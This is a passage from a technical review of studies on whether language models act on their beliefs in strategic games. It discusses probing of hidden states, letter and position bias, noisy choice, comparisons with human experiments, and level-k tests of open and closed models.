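An opponent who has played A in 30% of rounds gives −0.155 × −0.35, or about +0.05, which indicates the first type. If the prompt listed the two types in the opposite order, the same record would indicate the second. The predictor cannot handle this reversal, so the model must have combined the record with the stated strategies before the probe read the result. Some of this combining may still be accidental. Belinkov notes that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a probe on an untrained copy of Llama would show how much of the result does not depend on training.

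The team also used a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which measures how easily a probe learns its task as well as how accurate it becomes. In this method's setup, a sender must transmit the opponent's type in each game to a receiver who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first batch of answers uncompressed. Both sides then train a probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next, and so on. A probe that needs many examples to predict well compresses the early batches only slightly.

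With two types, an uncompressed answer takes one bit. Using the best layer of Llama shortened the message by a factor of 1.85, to about 0.54 bits per answer. The factor was 1.82 for Qwen3 and only 1.20 for gpt-oss. Early layers gave no saving in any of the models. The data came from 15 rounds from each of 500 games, and all rounds of a game have the same answer. If rounds from the same game fell into different batches, a probe could identify the game from its stated strategies and reproduce the answer it had already learned, which would inflate these figures.

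A more powerful probe, with two hidden layers, lost accuracy in the same way as the linear probe when the inference took more steps. This suggests that the lower accuracy in the harder conditions reflects the model's own difficulty with the inference rather than the linear probe's simplicity.

To test whether the estimate is still present when the model chooses, Sobotka and colleagues trained probes at successive layers to predict the truth about the opponent, the model's verbal answer and its next action. The later layers were often the best for predicting both the truth and the action. If the estimate had been readable halfway through the model but gone by the end, that would have suggested a failure to pass information along. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to read at around layer 30, and the model's action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order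 would be expected if the estimate feeds into the choice. But as the researchers acknowledge, the evidence is only correlational, and the estimate could become readable first without influencing the action.

### A correlation that should be close to zero

In the same layer-by-layer analysis, the correlation across games between the probed probability that the opponent plays A and the model's own probability of playing A stayed below 0.15 for Llama and Qwen3, and below 0.4 for gpt-oss. These figures appear to be strong evidence that the models don't use the probed belief, since a model that acts on its beliefs might be expected to show a much higher correlation.

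A perfect player would score zero, because its beliefs and actions would be uncorrelated across games. In the worked game, a belief of 0.7 that the opponent plays A makes B the best response. Exchanging the two rows of the payoff table, so that action A earns 6 and 5 points and action B earns 2 and 8, makes A the best response to the same belief. The experimenters draw every payoff independently from the same range, so the two tables are equally likely. A perfect player therefore chooses A in half of all games whatever its belief, even though it uses the belief in every game where the best response depends on it.

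A player who ignored the payoffs and copied the opponent's favourite letter would have a high correlation. Sobotka and colleagues therefore suggest that the lower correlations for Llama and Qwen3 may indicate better play. But a player who ignored the opponent would also have a correlation of zero, so the low correlations are not evidence that the models use the belief either.

The same data could provide a better test. Write p for the believed probability that the opponent plays A. The expected lead of action A over action B then has two parts:

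lead of A = average lead + (p − 0.5) × swing

The average lead is what A gains over B, on average, against an opponent who chooses between A and B by tossing a coin. The swing is A's lead when the opponent plays A minus its lead when the opponent plays B. In the worked game those leads are −4 and 3, so the average lead is −0.5 and the swing is −7. A belief of 0.7 that the opponent will play A gives −0.5 + 0.2 × (−7) = −1.9, the same 1.9-point disadvantage as before.

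Only the part with the swing depends on the opponent's habits. If a model's probability of choosing A rises and falls with the swing across games with the same average lead, the model is responding to how this opponent plays. If its choices follow only the average lead, it is ignoring the opponent. Neither result would show whether the model's response depends on the estimate that the probe reads, but the test needs no steering and would work on models whose hidden states researchers can't access.

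### A belief or a record of moves

The most serious problem is that the raw-record predictor came close to the probe in predicting the opponent's strategy, the quantity used in the payoff test. Another of the paper's findings may explain why. At round 15, probes could read the opponent's individual past moves from Llama's hidden state, and they learned to read the first and last moves faster than those from the middle rounds.

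Suppose that a set of weights w₁ reads the opponent's first move from the hidden state h, giving 1 for A and 0 for B, that w₂ does the same for the second move, and so on. Adding up the fifteen readings gives the number of times the opponent has played A:

w₁ · h + w₂ · h + … + w₁₅ · h = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₅) · h

The right-hand side is a single linear probe. It would output the count even if the model had stored fifteen separate moves and never added them up. The "internal belief" would then be a sum that the probe computed from the model's representation of the prompt.

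The strategy probe's best layer fits this reading. In Llama, the probe worked best at layer 10, while the opponent's type, which requires real inference, was easiest to decode at layer 40. Steering is open to the same doubt, because pushing along the summed direction also changes the record of each move. The action might change because of that altered record, even if the model uses no overall estimate.

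However, a count of the opponent's moves can be enough for a perfect belief about its strategy. If the opponent's rate of playing A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the opponent has played A in k of n rounds, the best estimate of the rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For seven A's in ten rounds, that is 8/12, or about 0.67. The estimate depends only on k and n, so a model with a perfect belief would hold exactly this number, and a formula applied to the raw record would come close to it too. The near-tie therefore can't show whether the model formed a belief, and testing that requires a quantity other than the opponent's strategy.

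The gap also appears with the model's verbal forecasts, but these do not settle the matter, because asking the model about the opponent may prompt it to add up the moves.

Sobotka and colleagues anticipate this objection. Their definition of an internal belief does not assume that the model uses it. If something else drives the action, they argue, the model has failed to use accurate information available to it, and that failure is the belief-action gap. On this view, an estimate that doesn't influence the choice is one way the gap can arise.

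The reply is right that a model that earns fewer points than its hidden state would allow is leaving something unused. But this does not show that the model had worked anything out. Suppose a prompt contains the numbers 37 and 58, and a linear formula can read each of them from the hidden state. Another linear formula can then read their sum, 95, whether or not the model ever adds them. If being readable were enough to make something a belief, every missed addition would count as a failure to act on a belief. The objection is weaker for the opponent's type and the Nash equilibrium, which no linear formula can get from the raw record, but the payoff test used neither.

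Readable information can also be hard to use. The models still have to compare two expected payoffs, which requires multiplying the estimate by the swing, and the swing changes from game to game. The first linear step of a later layer can take in both numbers but cannot multiply them. The models must do something like multiplication to identify an opponent's type, so they are capable of this step, but it could be where they go wrong.

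### Telling an ignored belief from one never formed

Two experiments together could separate the possibilities. One would test whether the model forms an overall estimate. Experimenters would fit a probe on prompts that list every round, then apply it unchanged to prompts that state the record in another form, such as "Player 1 has played A in 14 of 20 rounds". A probe that had been summing stored moves would fail on these prompts, because they contain no individual moves, but one that had been reading a common estimate should still work. This is a small-scale test of Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, since the model might store the same estimate in a different place for each kind of prompt.

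The other experiment would apply the same push to two prompts that share a game and history but end with different requests, one for a forecast of the opponent's play and the other for a move.

| Forecast changes? | Move changes? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model holds the estimate and uses it |
| Yes | No | The model holds the estimate and ignores it |
| No | Yes | The push acts on something else, such as a preference for a letter |
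| No | No | The probe did the counting, or the push missed the estimate |

Experimenters would have to leave out games with a dominant action, where changing the model's belief should not change its move. They should also repeat each trial with the rows of the payoff table exchanged. Steering that works through a belief about the opponent must then shift the action the opposite way, while steering that only favours the letter A would have the same effect in both versions. The steering experiments so far have measured only the model's moves, so where the effect was weak, the model may not have used its estimate of the opponent, or steering may not have changed that estimate.

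## The case that bias and noise distort the choice

A model could estimate its opponent accurately, use that estimate, and still lose points because something unrelated to the game, such as bias or noise, also affects its choice. A biased player leans the same way in every game, for example towards the action labelled A. A noisy player chooses the better action more often than the worse one, but it sometimes picks A when B is better and sometimes B when A is better.

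Sobotka and colleagues found that the model leaned strongly towards action A in 1,000 two-action games. For each game, they worked out the best response to the model's internal belief and recorded the probability the model gave that action. When the best response was A, the probability was often above 0.9. When it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely, even where the internal belief clearly favoured B.

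A player who cared only about points would treat the two groups of games alike, since swapping the rows of a payoff table gives an equally likely game in which the other letter is better. The high probabilities for A also don't show that the model plays well in half of the games, because a program that answered A without reading the prompt would give the best response a probability of 1 in the group where A is better and 0 in the other.

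### How a fixed preference changes a choice

A simple formula illustrates how a single preference could produce both halves of this pattern. Suppose that a model chooses A with the probability

P(A) = sigmoid(value difference + bias)

The value difference is A's lead over B in expected points, and the bias is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. With two actions, it gives the same probabilities as the softmax. The formula is an illustration, and Sobotka and colleagues did not fit it to their models.

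In the worked game, if the model believes the opponent will play A with probability 0.7, action A's expected payoff is 1.9 points lower than the other action's. Without a bias, the model would choose A with probability 0.13. A bias of 2 toward A raises the sum from −1.9 to 0.1 and the probability to 0.525, so the model chooses the worse action more than half the time, even though its forecast and its reading of the payoffs are still correct. Swapping the two rows of the payoff table puts A ahead by 1.9 points, and the same bias then raises its probability from 0.87 to 0.98.

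| Lead of A in points | P(A) with no bias | P(A) with a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| −1.9 | 0.13 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.9997 |

The formula also explains why the model's probability of choosing the better action varies more when that action is B. When A is better by 1 to 4 points, the bias adds to its lead, and the model chooses it with a probability between 0.95 and 0.998. When B is better by 1 to 4 points, the bias works against its lead, and the probability ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. The same differences in payoff produce a wider range for B because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at its ends. The wider range is therefore not evidence that the model is more erratic when B is better.

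A bias can raise or lower a player's average loss, depending on the game. A bias of 2 toward A raises the loss from 0.25 to 1.00 points a round in the worked game, where B is better, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.04 when the rows are exchanged and A is better. The harm is larger than the help because a player who already tends to choose A when A is better has little left to gain.

Lowering the temperature does not remove the bias. At temperature zero, a player with a bias of 2 would choose A in both versions of the worked game, losing nothing in one and the full 1.9 points a round in the other.

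The effect of a bias over many games depends on how often the two actions are close in value. Under the same sampling rules, the better action leads by less than 2 points in about 44% of games. At temperature zero, a preference for A worth 2 points would reverse the choice in the half of those games where B is better, or about 22% of all games. The player would still cover about 84% of the distance from coin-tosser to ceiling, because the two actions are worth nearly the same in the games it gets wrong. To fall to Llama's 34.4%, a player with accurate beliefs would have to prefer A by about 5 points, half of the largest possible payoff. This comparison is rough because Llama's figure does not assume temperature zero.

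A preference of that size would also explain why Llama appears to have missed dominant actions. Uncertainty about the opponent cannot explain this, because a dominant action is best whatever the opponent does. A preference for a letter doesn't depend on predicting the opponent's move, so it can outweigh a dominant action as easily as any other action with the same lead.

### First place or the letter A

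The April 2026 version of the paper attributed the imbalance to position and called it a first-item bias. But action A always came first in the prompts behind that result, so a bias toward the letter A would have produced the same answers as a bias toward the first item.

For the revised version, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the analysis with B listed first. A bias toward the first-listed option would now have favoured B, but the extra probability stayed on A, so they renamed the effect an action-letter bias.

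Researchers had already found the same ambiguity in multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that models changed their answers when the order of the options changed, mainly because the models preferred certain option letters. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr and colleagues (2024) reported that the order of the actions influenced models' choices in two-player games. The revised Llama result is closer to the multiple-choice finding than the April version was.

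Experimenters often shuffle a list of actions to guard against order effects. But if each action keeps its letter when it moves, shuffling evens out a preference for the first position and not a preference for the letter A. To even out both, experimenters also have to change which action carries which letter.

A full design presents each game in four ways, with each action under each letter and in each place. Call the action in the worked game that earns 2 or 8 points the 2-or-8 action. Its log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the model chooses it divided by the probability that the model does not, which is the number that goes into the sigmoid. If the influences simply add up, the four prompts give:

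| Letter of the 2-or-8 action | Place in the list | Log-odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | value + letter + place |
| A | Second | value + letter − place |
| B | First | value − letter + place |
| B | Second | value − letter − place |

"Value" is the part that depends on the payoffs and the forecast. "Letter" is what an action gains by being labeled A and loses by being labeled B, and "place" is what it gains by coming first and loses by coming second. The April prompts covered only the top and bottom rows of the table. Letter and place have the same sign as each other in both rows, so those prompts could show only their sum.

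The two middle rows come from the prompts that list B first. In these prompts, the lean towards A is the letter effect minus the place effect, instead of their sum. If A stays ahead in both orders, the preference for the letter must be larger than any preference for a place, but the preference for a place need not be zero. For example, a lean of 2 with A first and 1 with B first would mean a letter effect of 1.5 and a place effect of 0.5. Sobotka and colleagues show the two orders as histograms but do not estimate the two effects, so there may still be a weaker position bias alongside the letter bias.

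The four-way design also tests whether the influences are additive. If they are, moving the 2-or-8 action from first place to second should lower its log-odds by the same amount whether its letter is A or B. If the drop differs between letters, letter and place interact, and a single figure for either would be misleading.

Testing the choice with other labels would also help. Sobotka and colleagues report results with the letters Z and Y only for beliefs, not for the lean in the choice. A strong preference for the letter A could hide a preference for whichever option comes first, and a pair of labels that the model favours equally would reveal it. Other labels could also help show where the preference comes from. In ordinary text, option A nearly always comes first, so a model could have learned to favour early options and then associated that preference with the letter. The direction varies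 between models, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini leans towards B.

### Cancelling the bias by swapping letters

Experimenters who can see a model's probabilities can remove a constant bias toward one letter without knowing its size. They present the game twice, swapping the letters A and B throughout the second prompt, and average the log-odds of the same action across both prompts.

In the worked game with a bias of 2, the 2-or-8 action carries the letter A in the first prompt and has log-odds of −1.9 + 2 = 0.1. In the second prompt it carries the letter B, so the bias counts against it, and its log-odds are −1.9 − 2 = −3.9. The average is

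(0.1 − 3.9) / 2 = −1.9

This is the value difference without the bias, and the sigmoid converts it to a probability of 0.13. Half the difference between the two log-odds, (0.1 + 3.9) / 2 = 2, is the bias.

Averaging the probabilities does not work as well. The 2-or-8 action has a probability of 0.525 in one prompt and 0.02 in the other. The average is 0.27, about twice the unbiased figure. The bias adds a constant to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on how close in probability the two actions would be without it.

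If the experimenters swap only the letters and leave the underlying actions in their places, averaging the results won't remove a preference for the first place. Swapping the letters and the places together cancels both the letter preference and the place preference. If a model returns only its chosen letter, the experimenters can still compare its answers to the two prompts. A player with a bias of 2 at temperature zero would answer A both times, and so choose a different underlying action each time. A player who followed only the payoffs would do this only if the two actions were tied.

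The average removes only effects that depend on the labels. A model might also favor the row with the largest single payoff, the 8, or outcomes in which the opponent also does well. Such a preference stays with the row when the letters change, so it remains in the average and looks like part of the action's value.

Averaging over the letter swap also doesn't remove any tendency to copy the model's supposed past moves, because the experimenters swap the letters in the history too, so the copied move is still the same action. Such copying would resemble the frequency bias that models show in bandit problems.

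### Noise that follows the payoffs

Economists described imperfect choice formally long before anyone tested language models in games. A quantal response is a rule under which a player is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, test a version with four conditions. Every action has some chance of being chosen. The probabilities change smoothly with the expected payoffs. An action becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises while the other action's payoff stays the same. The action with the higher expected payoff is always more likely, and two equally good actions each have a probability of one half.

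The most familiar rule of this kind, for two actions, is

P(A) = sigmoid(λ × value difference)

where λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best response. In the worked game, where A is 1.9 points behind, its probability is 0.28 if λ is 0.5, 0.13 if λ is 1 and 0.02 if λ is 2. The biased player described earlier has the same formula with λ = 1 and a constant added. The constant breaks the last of the four conditions, because two equally good actions no longer have equal chances.

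Friedman and Ward tested these conditions on students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In their games, player 1 chose up or down and player 2 chose left or right. Player 1 earned between 1 and 80 points, depending on the game, if the moves were up and left, and 20 points if they were down and right. Player 2 earned 20 points for the other two combinations of moves, and every other payoff was zero. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning $10. In the main treatment, 110 people first chose actions only. They then played each of six such games five times, each time stating the probability that someone from the first stage had made a given move and choosing their own action. They saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience.

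For any given belief, people more often chose the action with the higher expected payoff. Their chance of choosing an action also rose and fell with their stated belief, even when the best response stayed the same. This variation would not appear if people played the best response apart from a fixed rate of slips. It suggests that they respond to how much better an action is as well as to which one is better.

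Choices were best responses to stated beliefs 64% of the time for player 1 and 85% of the time for player 2. Player 2 had the easier task. Both of that player's winning outcomes earned 20 points, so player 2 only had to judge which move the opponent was more likely to make. Player 1 had to weigh the probabilities against unequal payoffs, and the low average came mainly from the games where up earned very little. When up earns 1 point, a player who should choose it but doesn't loses at most a 1% chance of the prize, so even frequent errors there barely reduce the chance of winning.

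### How often people act on their stated beliefs

Raw rates are hard to compare across experiments with different numbers of options, so the last column rescales each group's rate, with random clicking at 0% and perfect consistency at 100%. The first two rates in the table are from Nyarko and Schotter (2002) and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, as reported in Wolff and Folli's list of earlier studies. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's rate was 59% when people stated their beliefs before acting.

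| Experiment | Options | Random clicking | Best-response rate | Distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 33% | 52% | 28% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 25% | 68% | 58% |
| Friedman and Ward, player 1 | 2 | 50% | 64% | 28% |
| Friedman and Ward, player 2 | 2 | 50% | 85% | 70% |

On this scale, the participants in Wolff and Folli's four-box experiment were more consistent than those in Nyarko and Schotter's games, although their raw rate was lower. The games also differed in difficulty and stakes, so we can infer little about the participants from the ranking.

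Some of the inconsistency comes from variation in people's beliefs. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, the highest and lowest of a person's five answers to the same question differed by 23 percentage points on average. Misreporting cannot explain all of this, because people's actions changed along with their answers. The researchers used a statistical model of each participant to predict choices under two assumptions: steady beliefs with noisy actions, and noisy beliefs with actions that were always the best response to them. Both sets of predictions fitted the observed choices equally well on average, so noise in beliefs mattered about as much as noise in actions.

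Noisy beliefs lower the measured rate more than one might expect. In Wolff and Folli's model, the belief a person acts on and the belief the person reports are separate draws from a range. Suppose there are two actions, and each draw has a probability ε of favouring the wrong one. The choice matches the report if both draws are right or both are wrong:

measured rate = (1 − ε)² + ε²

With an ε of 0.15, the measured rate is about 75%, the same as Nyarko and Schotter's. A person in this model chooses the better action 85% of the time, but the experimenter records a mismatch in about a quarter of the rounds. When both draws are wrong, the experimenter records a best response even though the choice was a mistake.

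The model also explains why larger samples of other people's choices did not raise the overall rate in Wolff and Folli's experiment. When a participant's stated belief agreed with the sample about the best box, the fitted rate rose from about 74% for the smallest samples to 81% for the largest. When the two disagreed, it fell from 62% to 47%, since information that contradicts a prior opinion can leave a person less certain. The rise and the fall roughly offset each other.

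In the same data, best responses were also more common when a mistake meant a larger expected loss. When a belief favoured the best box over the next one by an extra 10 percentage points, there were about 6 more best responses per hundred choices, although this estimate is imprecise. A statistical model that used both the expected loss and a measure of uncertainty predicted choices better than one that used the expected loss alone.

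Noise does not explain every mismatch between people's beliefs and choices. In a later experiment by the same team, 30 of 110 participants chose the box that was worst according to their own stated beliefs in at least half of the rounds. Someone clicking at random would pick that box a quarter of the time, and a noisy player who preferred higher payoffs would pick it less often. These participants may have misunderstood the aim of the game and tried to match the other player's box. Wolff and Folli excluded them under a rule fixed in advance.

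People respond to labels too. The opponents in this experiment were 360 participants in an earlier study, who had chosen among boxes that differed only in the letter, number or symbol on them. Their choices were significantly uneven for 15 of the 24 sets of labels, compared with about one expected by chance. But each player wanted to avoid the other's box, so anyone who expected others to favour a certain label had a good reason to choose another. In the language models' games, the letters carry no information about the payoffs or the opponent.

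### Telling noise from bias

Noise alone cannot explain Llama's play, at least in the standard form with λ. Under the sampling rules used earlier, a player with accurate beliefs and no bias would cover 34.4% of the distance from coin-tosser to ceiling if λ were about 0.18. Such a player is barely sensitive to payoffs. When a dominant action has a typical lead of 3.3 points, the player gives it a probability of only 0.65. Since no action can lead by more than 10 points, the player never gives one a probability above about 0.86, so it cannot produce the probabilities above 0.9 that Sobotka and colleagues often observed for A. Noise would also affect A and B equally.

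Bias and noise can both affect the same choice. A graph of the model's log-odds for A against A's lead in points would show the two separately. Noise makes the line shallow, because a large lead changes the choice only a little. A letter bias moves the whole line up or down, so the log-odds are not zero when the two actions are equally good. The experimenters already have the probabilities and payoffs needed for this graph. They could also measure the shift directly with games in which every outcome pays 5 points. A quantal response would give each letter a probability of one half in these games, so any preference for one letter would have to come from the labels, their order or the record of past moves.

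Raising the stakes may not show whether errors come from noise or from a constant bias, because both kinds become rarer as the better action's lead grows. In the earlier illustration, a bias of 2 gives A a probability of 0.525 when it is 1.9 points behind and 0.018 when it is 6 points behind. Varying the lead does help distinguish a bias that is weighed against the payoffs from a habit that operates regardless of them. A model that answered A out of habit 40% of the time and otherwise chose perfectly would choose a better action B with probability 0.6, whether B led by 1 point or by 9.

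Changing the lead is also safer than multiplying every payoff in the prompt by ten. Larger payoffs give people in a laboratory a reason to take more care because they receive real money. A language model receives only a number in the text, and it may not treat 42 points as ten times as important as 4.2. Comparing close games with lopsided ones on the same scale avoids this problem.

Noise means something different in a model than in a person. A person who faces the same choice twice may answer differently, and experimenters estimate noise from such repetitions. A language model given the same prompt computes essentially the same probabilities each time, so its answers do not vary at temperature zero. They can still vary between prompts that pose the same problem, for example when the opponent's moves appear in a different order but with the same totals. If the log-odds for A changed a great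 deal between such prompts without favoring either option on average, the model would be noisy in a way that affects its payoff, and swapping the letters would not fix this.

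## The case that capable models do best-respond

Most of the bias and missed dominant actions described so far come from mid-sized open-weight models that had to answer with a single letter. Some researchers report that more capable models, when allowed to reason before answering, do choose the best action given their beliefs. If they are right, the belief-action gap is a limitation of certain models and prompts.

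Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli make the fullest case for this view in *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025). They divide strategic thinking into forming beliefs about other players, evaluating the possible actions, and choosing one. Earlier studies mostly checked whether models played equilibrium strategies. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* instead tests whether a model's choice suits its beliefs, because an equilibrium strategy can be a poor response to an opponent who does not play one.

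### Three games and eight models

The prompts give all the rules and payoffs of a one-shot game, so only the other players' choices are uncertain. The researchers describe beliefs about those choices using level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without considering the other players, for example at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Experimenters can set a model's belief by stating its opponent's level, then calculate the action that should follow.

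In the beauty contest, eleven players each choose a number between 1,250 and 8,761, and the player whose number is closest to 0.9 times the average wins a fixed prize. A level-1 player assumes the others choose at random, which gives an average of about 5,005, and so chooses 0.9 times that, or 4,505. A level-2 player assumes the others are level-1 and chooses 4,054. In the money request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best response is 20.

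Both games are so widely discussed that a model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers therefore added a context-free game, a bare payoff table with no story. One player chooses a letter from A to F and the other a letter from K to P, and both receive the same number of points. Working through the printed payoffs gives these answers for the first player:

| Level | Expected move of the other player | Best response | Payoff |
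|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | C | 63.7 on average |
| 2 | K | B | 77 |
| 3 | N | D | 82 |
| 4 | O | E | 85 |
| 5 | P | F | 94 |
| 6 | M | A | 96 |

Each of the first six levels has a different answer, and the order follows no simple rule that a model could extend without reading the payoffs. From level 7 on, the answers alternate between F and A.

The eight models were OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 32B.

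### Best responses to a stated opponent

When the prompt stated the opponent's level, most of the models could best-respond at fairly deep levels, and reasoning models did clearly better than the others. The number of tokens a model wrote did not explain the differences. Accuracy was lowest in the beauty contest, which the researchers attributed to errors in decimal arithmetic.

The scoring of that game was stricter than its rules for winning. Suppose ten level-1 opponents all choose 4,505. The experimenters count an answer as correct if it is within 5% of 4,054, but any number from about 3,430 to just under 4,505 wins the prize. A model that reasons one level too deep and answers 3,649 would still win, but its answer is scored as wrong. Widening the tolerance to 10% often raised accuracy, but this does not show that arithmetic was the problem, because neighbouring levels are 10% apart and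 the wider band also includes the answer one level deeper.

These results cover only the step from a belief to an action, because the experimenters supplied the belief. In other runs, the models formed their own beliefs while playing a beauty contest with numbers from 0 to 100 and a multiplier of two-thirds. The experimenters changed only the description of the opponents. The models typically reasoned two to four levels deep against humans, while all eight typically chose the equilibrium answer of zero against copies of themselves. This is good evidence that beliefs about an opponent affect these models' choices.

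The models differed more in the money request game. In its equilibrium, players choose at random among requests from 15 to 20, with unequal probabilities, and each of these requests earns 20 shekels on average. Models that reasoned about the equilibrium tended to settle on one or two of these numbers instead of mixing, which earns just as much on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. DeepSeek R1 mentioned Nash in 345 of its 500 reasoning traces and chose a number outside 15 to 20 in only 13 of those. Claude 3.7 without thinking mentioned it in 177 traces and chose outside the range in 149. In some of those traces, the model may have mentioned the equilibrium only to reject it, but the difference suggests that the weaker models often named the concept without applying it.

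### Whether the method builds coherence in

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli estimate a model's unprompted beliefs from its choices and reasoning traces. Inferring a belief from a choice is circular. In the context-free game, every letter from A to F is the best response at some level, so a model that picked a letter blindly would still appear to hold a belief that justified its choice.

A reasoning trace gives some independent evidence, because the belief it states can conflict with the final answer. But the model writes the trace first and then chooses with the trace as part of its input. If the stated belief and the answer agree, the model may have used what it wrote, or it may have written a justification for an answer it already favoured. The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on traces being faithful, and report that asking for a trace only mildly affected how deeply the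 models reasoned.

Traces can also be hard to interpret consistently. In two examples from the beauty contest, Claude 3.7 with thinking chose 3,650, but it labeled the choice level-3 reasoning in one and level 2 in the other. An analyst who relied on these labels would record different beliefs for identical choices.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) avoid the shared text by asking for the action and the belief in separate calls. They tested three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small card, dice and board games. The models chose a best response to their stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choices. Where a model's action responded to the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5, 17 points above for Mistral Nemo, and 4 points below for OLMo 2.

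These models covered between 5% and 24% of the distance from random to perfect consistency, compared with 28% to 70% for people in much simpler games. But the separate calls also have a weakness, because the belief prompt told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent and the action prompt did not describe the opponent. A model could therefore have acted sensibly on one belief and reported another.

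### Newer models and noisy opponents

The most recent test of capable models is *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026). It studied Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched on where available. A search found no similar tests on models released since mid-2026.

Zhang and Sarkar had another model extract the expected opponent action from each trace. That model was not shown the final choice, so it could not fit the belief to the action. They used four games in which the answer is different for each level. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the prompt gave 30 of the opponent's past moves, and the model being tested had to infer the level. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models, with the least noisy set of past moves used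 for the second condition.

| Game | Level described | Level inferred from moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the prompt described the level, the models' stated beliefs and actions agreed closely at every depth. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy in all four games because it usually stopped one level short. Each step in its chain was a correct best response, so its mistake was in the belief.

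The second condition appears to show a clear belief-action gap. In the modified money request game, players ask for 50 to 70 points, and asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24. Against the most sophisticated opponent, who typically asks for 52, the request scored as correct is 50. In their traces, the models identified this opponent almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, which is what a player who ignores the opponent would choose.

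Asking for 70 may have been the better choice, because the opponent's past moves were noisy. Under Zhang and Sarkar's sampling formula, this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time:

average for 50 = 50 + 0.76 × 24 ≈ 68.2 points

Asking for 70 guarantees 70 points. An opponent one level lower makes the typical request of 54 about 84% of the time, and the level-k answer of 52 averages about 72 points against it. The models therefore gave up the level-k answer when it stopped being worth more than 70. They may have weighed the whole record, or they may have fallen back on a default that happened to score well.

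Noise could also explain much of the collapse in the Nash demand game. Each player asks for 1 to 20 points. If the requests add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less gets 80% of its request and the other gets nothing. Against a level-2 opponent, whose typical request is 18, the answer scored as correct is 17. But by the same formula, the opponent asks for 18 only 43% of the time and usually asks for less otherwise, so a request of 17 averages 5.8 points and a request of 14 averages about 10. A player who forecast the opponent perfectly and best-responded would therefore be marked wrong, so the low accuracy is not good evidence of poor beliefs or poor choices.

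### The closed models

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the parts of their study that don't require hidden states on three closed models, available only through their developers' services. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write on a scratchpad first.

The closed models' verbal beliefs were as accurate as those of the best open-weight model or slightly more so, and the scratchpad models' were much more accurate in almost all cases. When the models had to identify an opponent's type, adding red and blue rounds made GPT-5.4 mini less accurate, as it had the open-weight models. It made the two scratchpad models more accurate, probably because the extra strategies gave them more ways to tell the types apart. As a game went on, all three models' belief changes drifted away from those that probability theory prescribes, but the scratchpad models' drifted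 more slowly.

GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards the letter B, where Llama had leaned towards A. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 mostly lost the letter bias.

The payoff test covered only GPT-5.4 mini, on 300 games. In 8.5% of the two-action games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own verbal belief. The figure for the open-weight models was about 95%, but the two numbers are probably not comparable because the open-weight test scored each model's full probabilities. It therefore counted a gain even when a model gave the worse action only a 1% chance.

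Sobotka and colleagues do not explain how they obtained GPT-5.4 mini's policy. With reasonably accurate beliefs, a figure as low as 8.5% is possible only if the recorded policy put all or nearly all of its probability on one action in most games. The 8.5% would then be roughly the share of games in which the model chose the worse action even though its own forecast favored the better one. A fair comparison with the open-weight models would need the figure for each model's most likely action, which has not been published.

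In two-action games, GPT-5.4 mini's average payoff was close to what it would have earned by best-responding to its verbal beliefs. It answered without a scratchpad, so forbidding written reasoning is not enough to cause a large belief-action gap in games this simple.

### From two actions to three

With three actions, the share of games in which GPT-5.4 mini would have gained rose from 8.5% to 28.1%. Part of the increase arises because dominant actions are much rarer in random games with three actions than in those with two, and because a third action gives the model another way to be wrong. The table shows the effect of adjusting for both, assuming that GPT-5.4 mini always commits to one action and never passes up a dominant one.

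| | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a gain from the best response | 8.5% | 28.1% |
| Games without a dominant action | 50% | 89% |
| Gains as a share of those games | 17% | 32% |
| Chance that a random choice is not the best | 50% | 67% |
| Gains relative to random choice | 0.34 | 0.47 |

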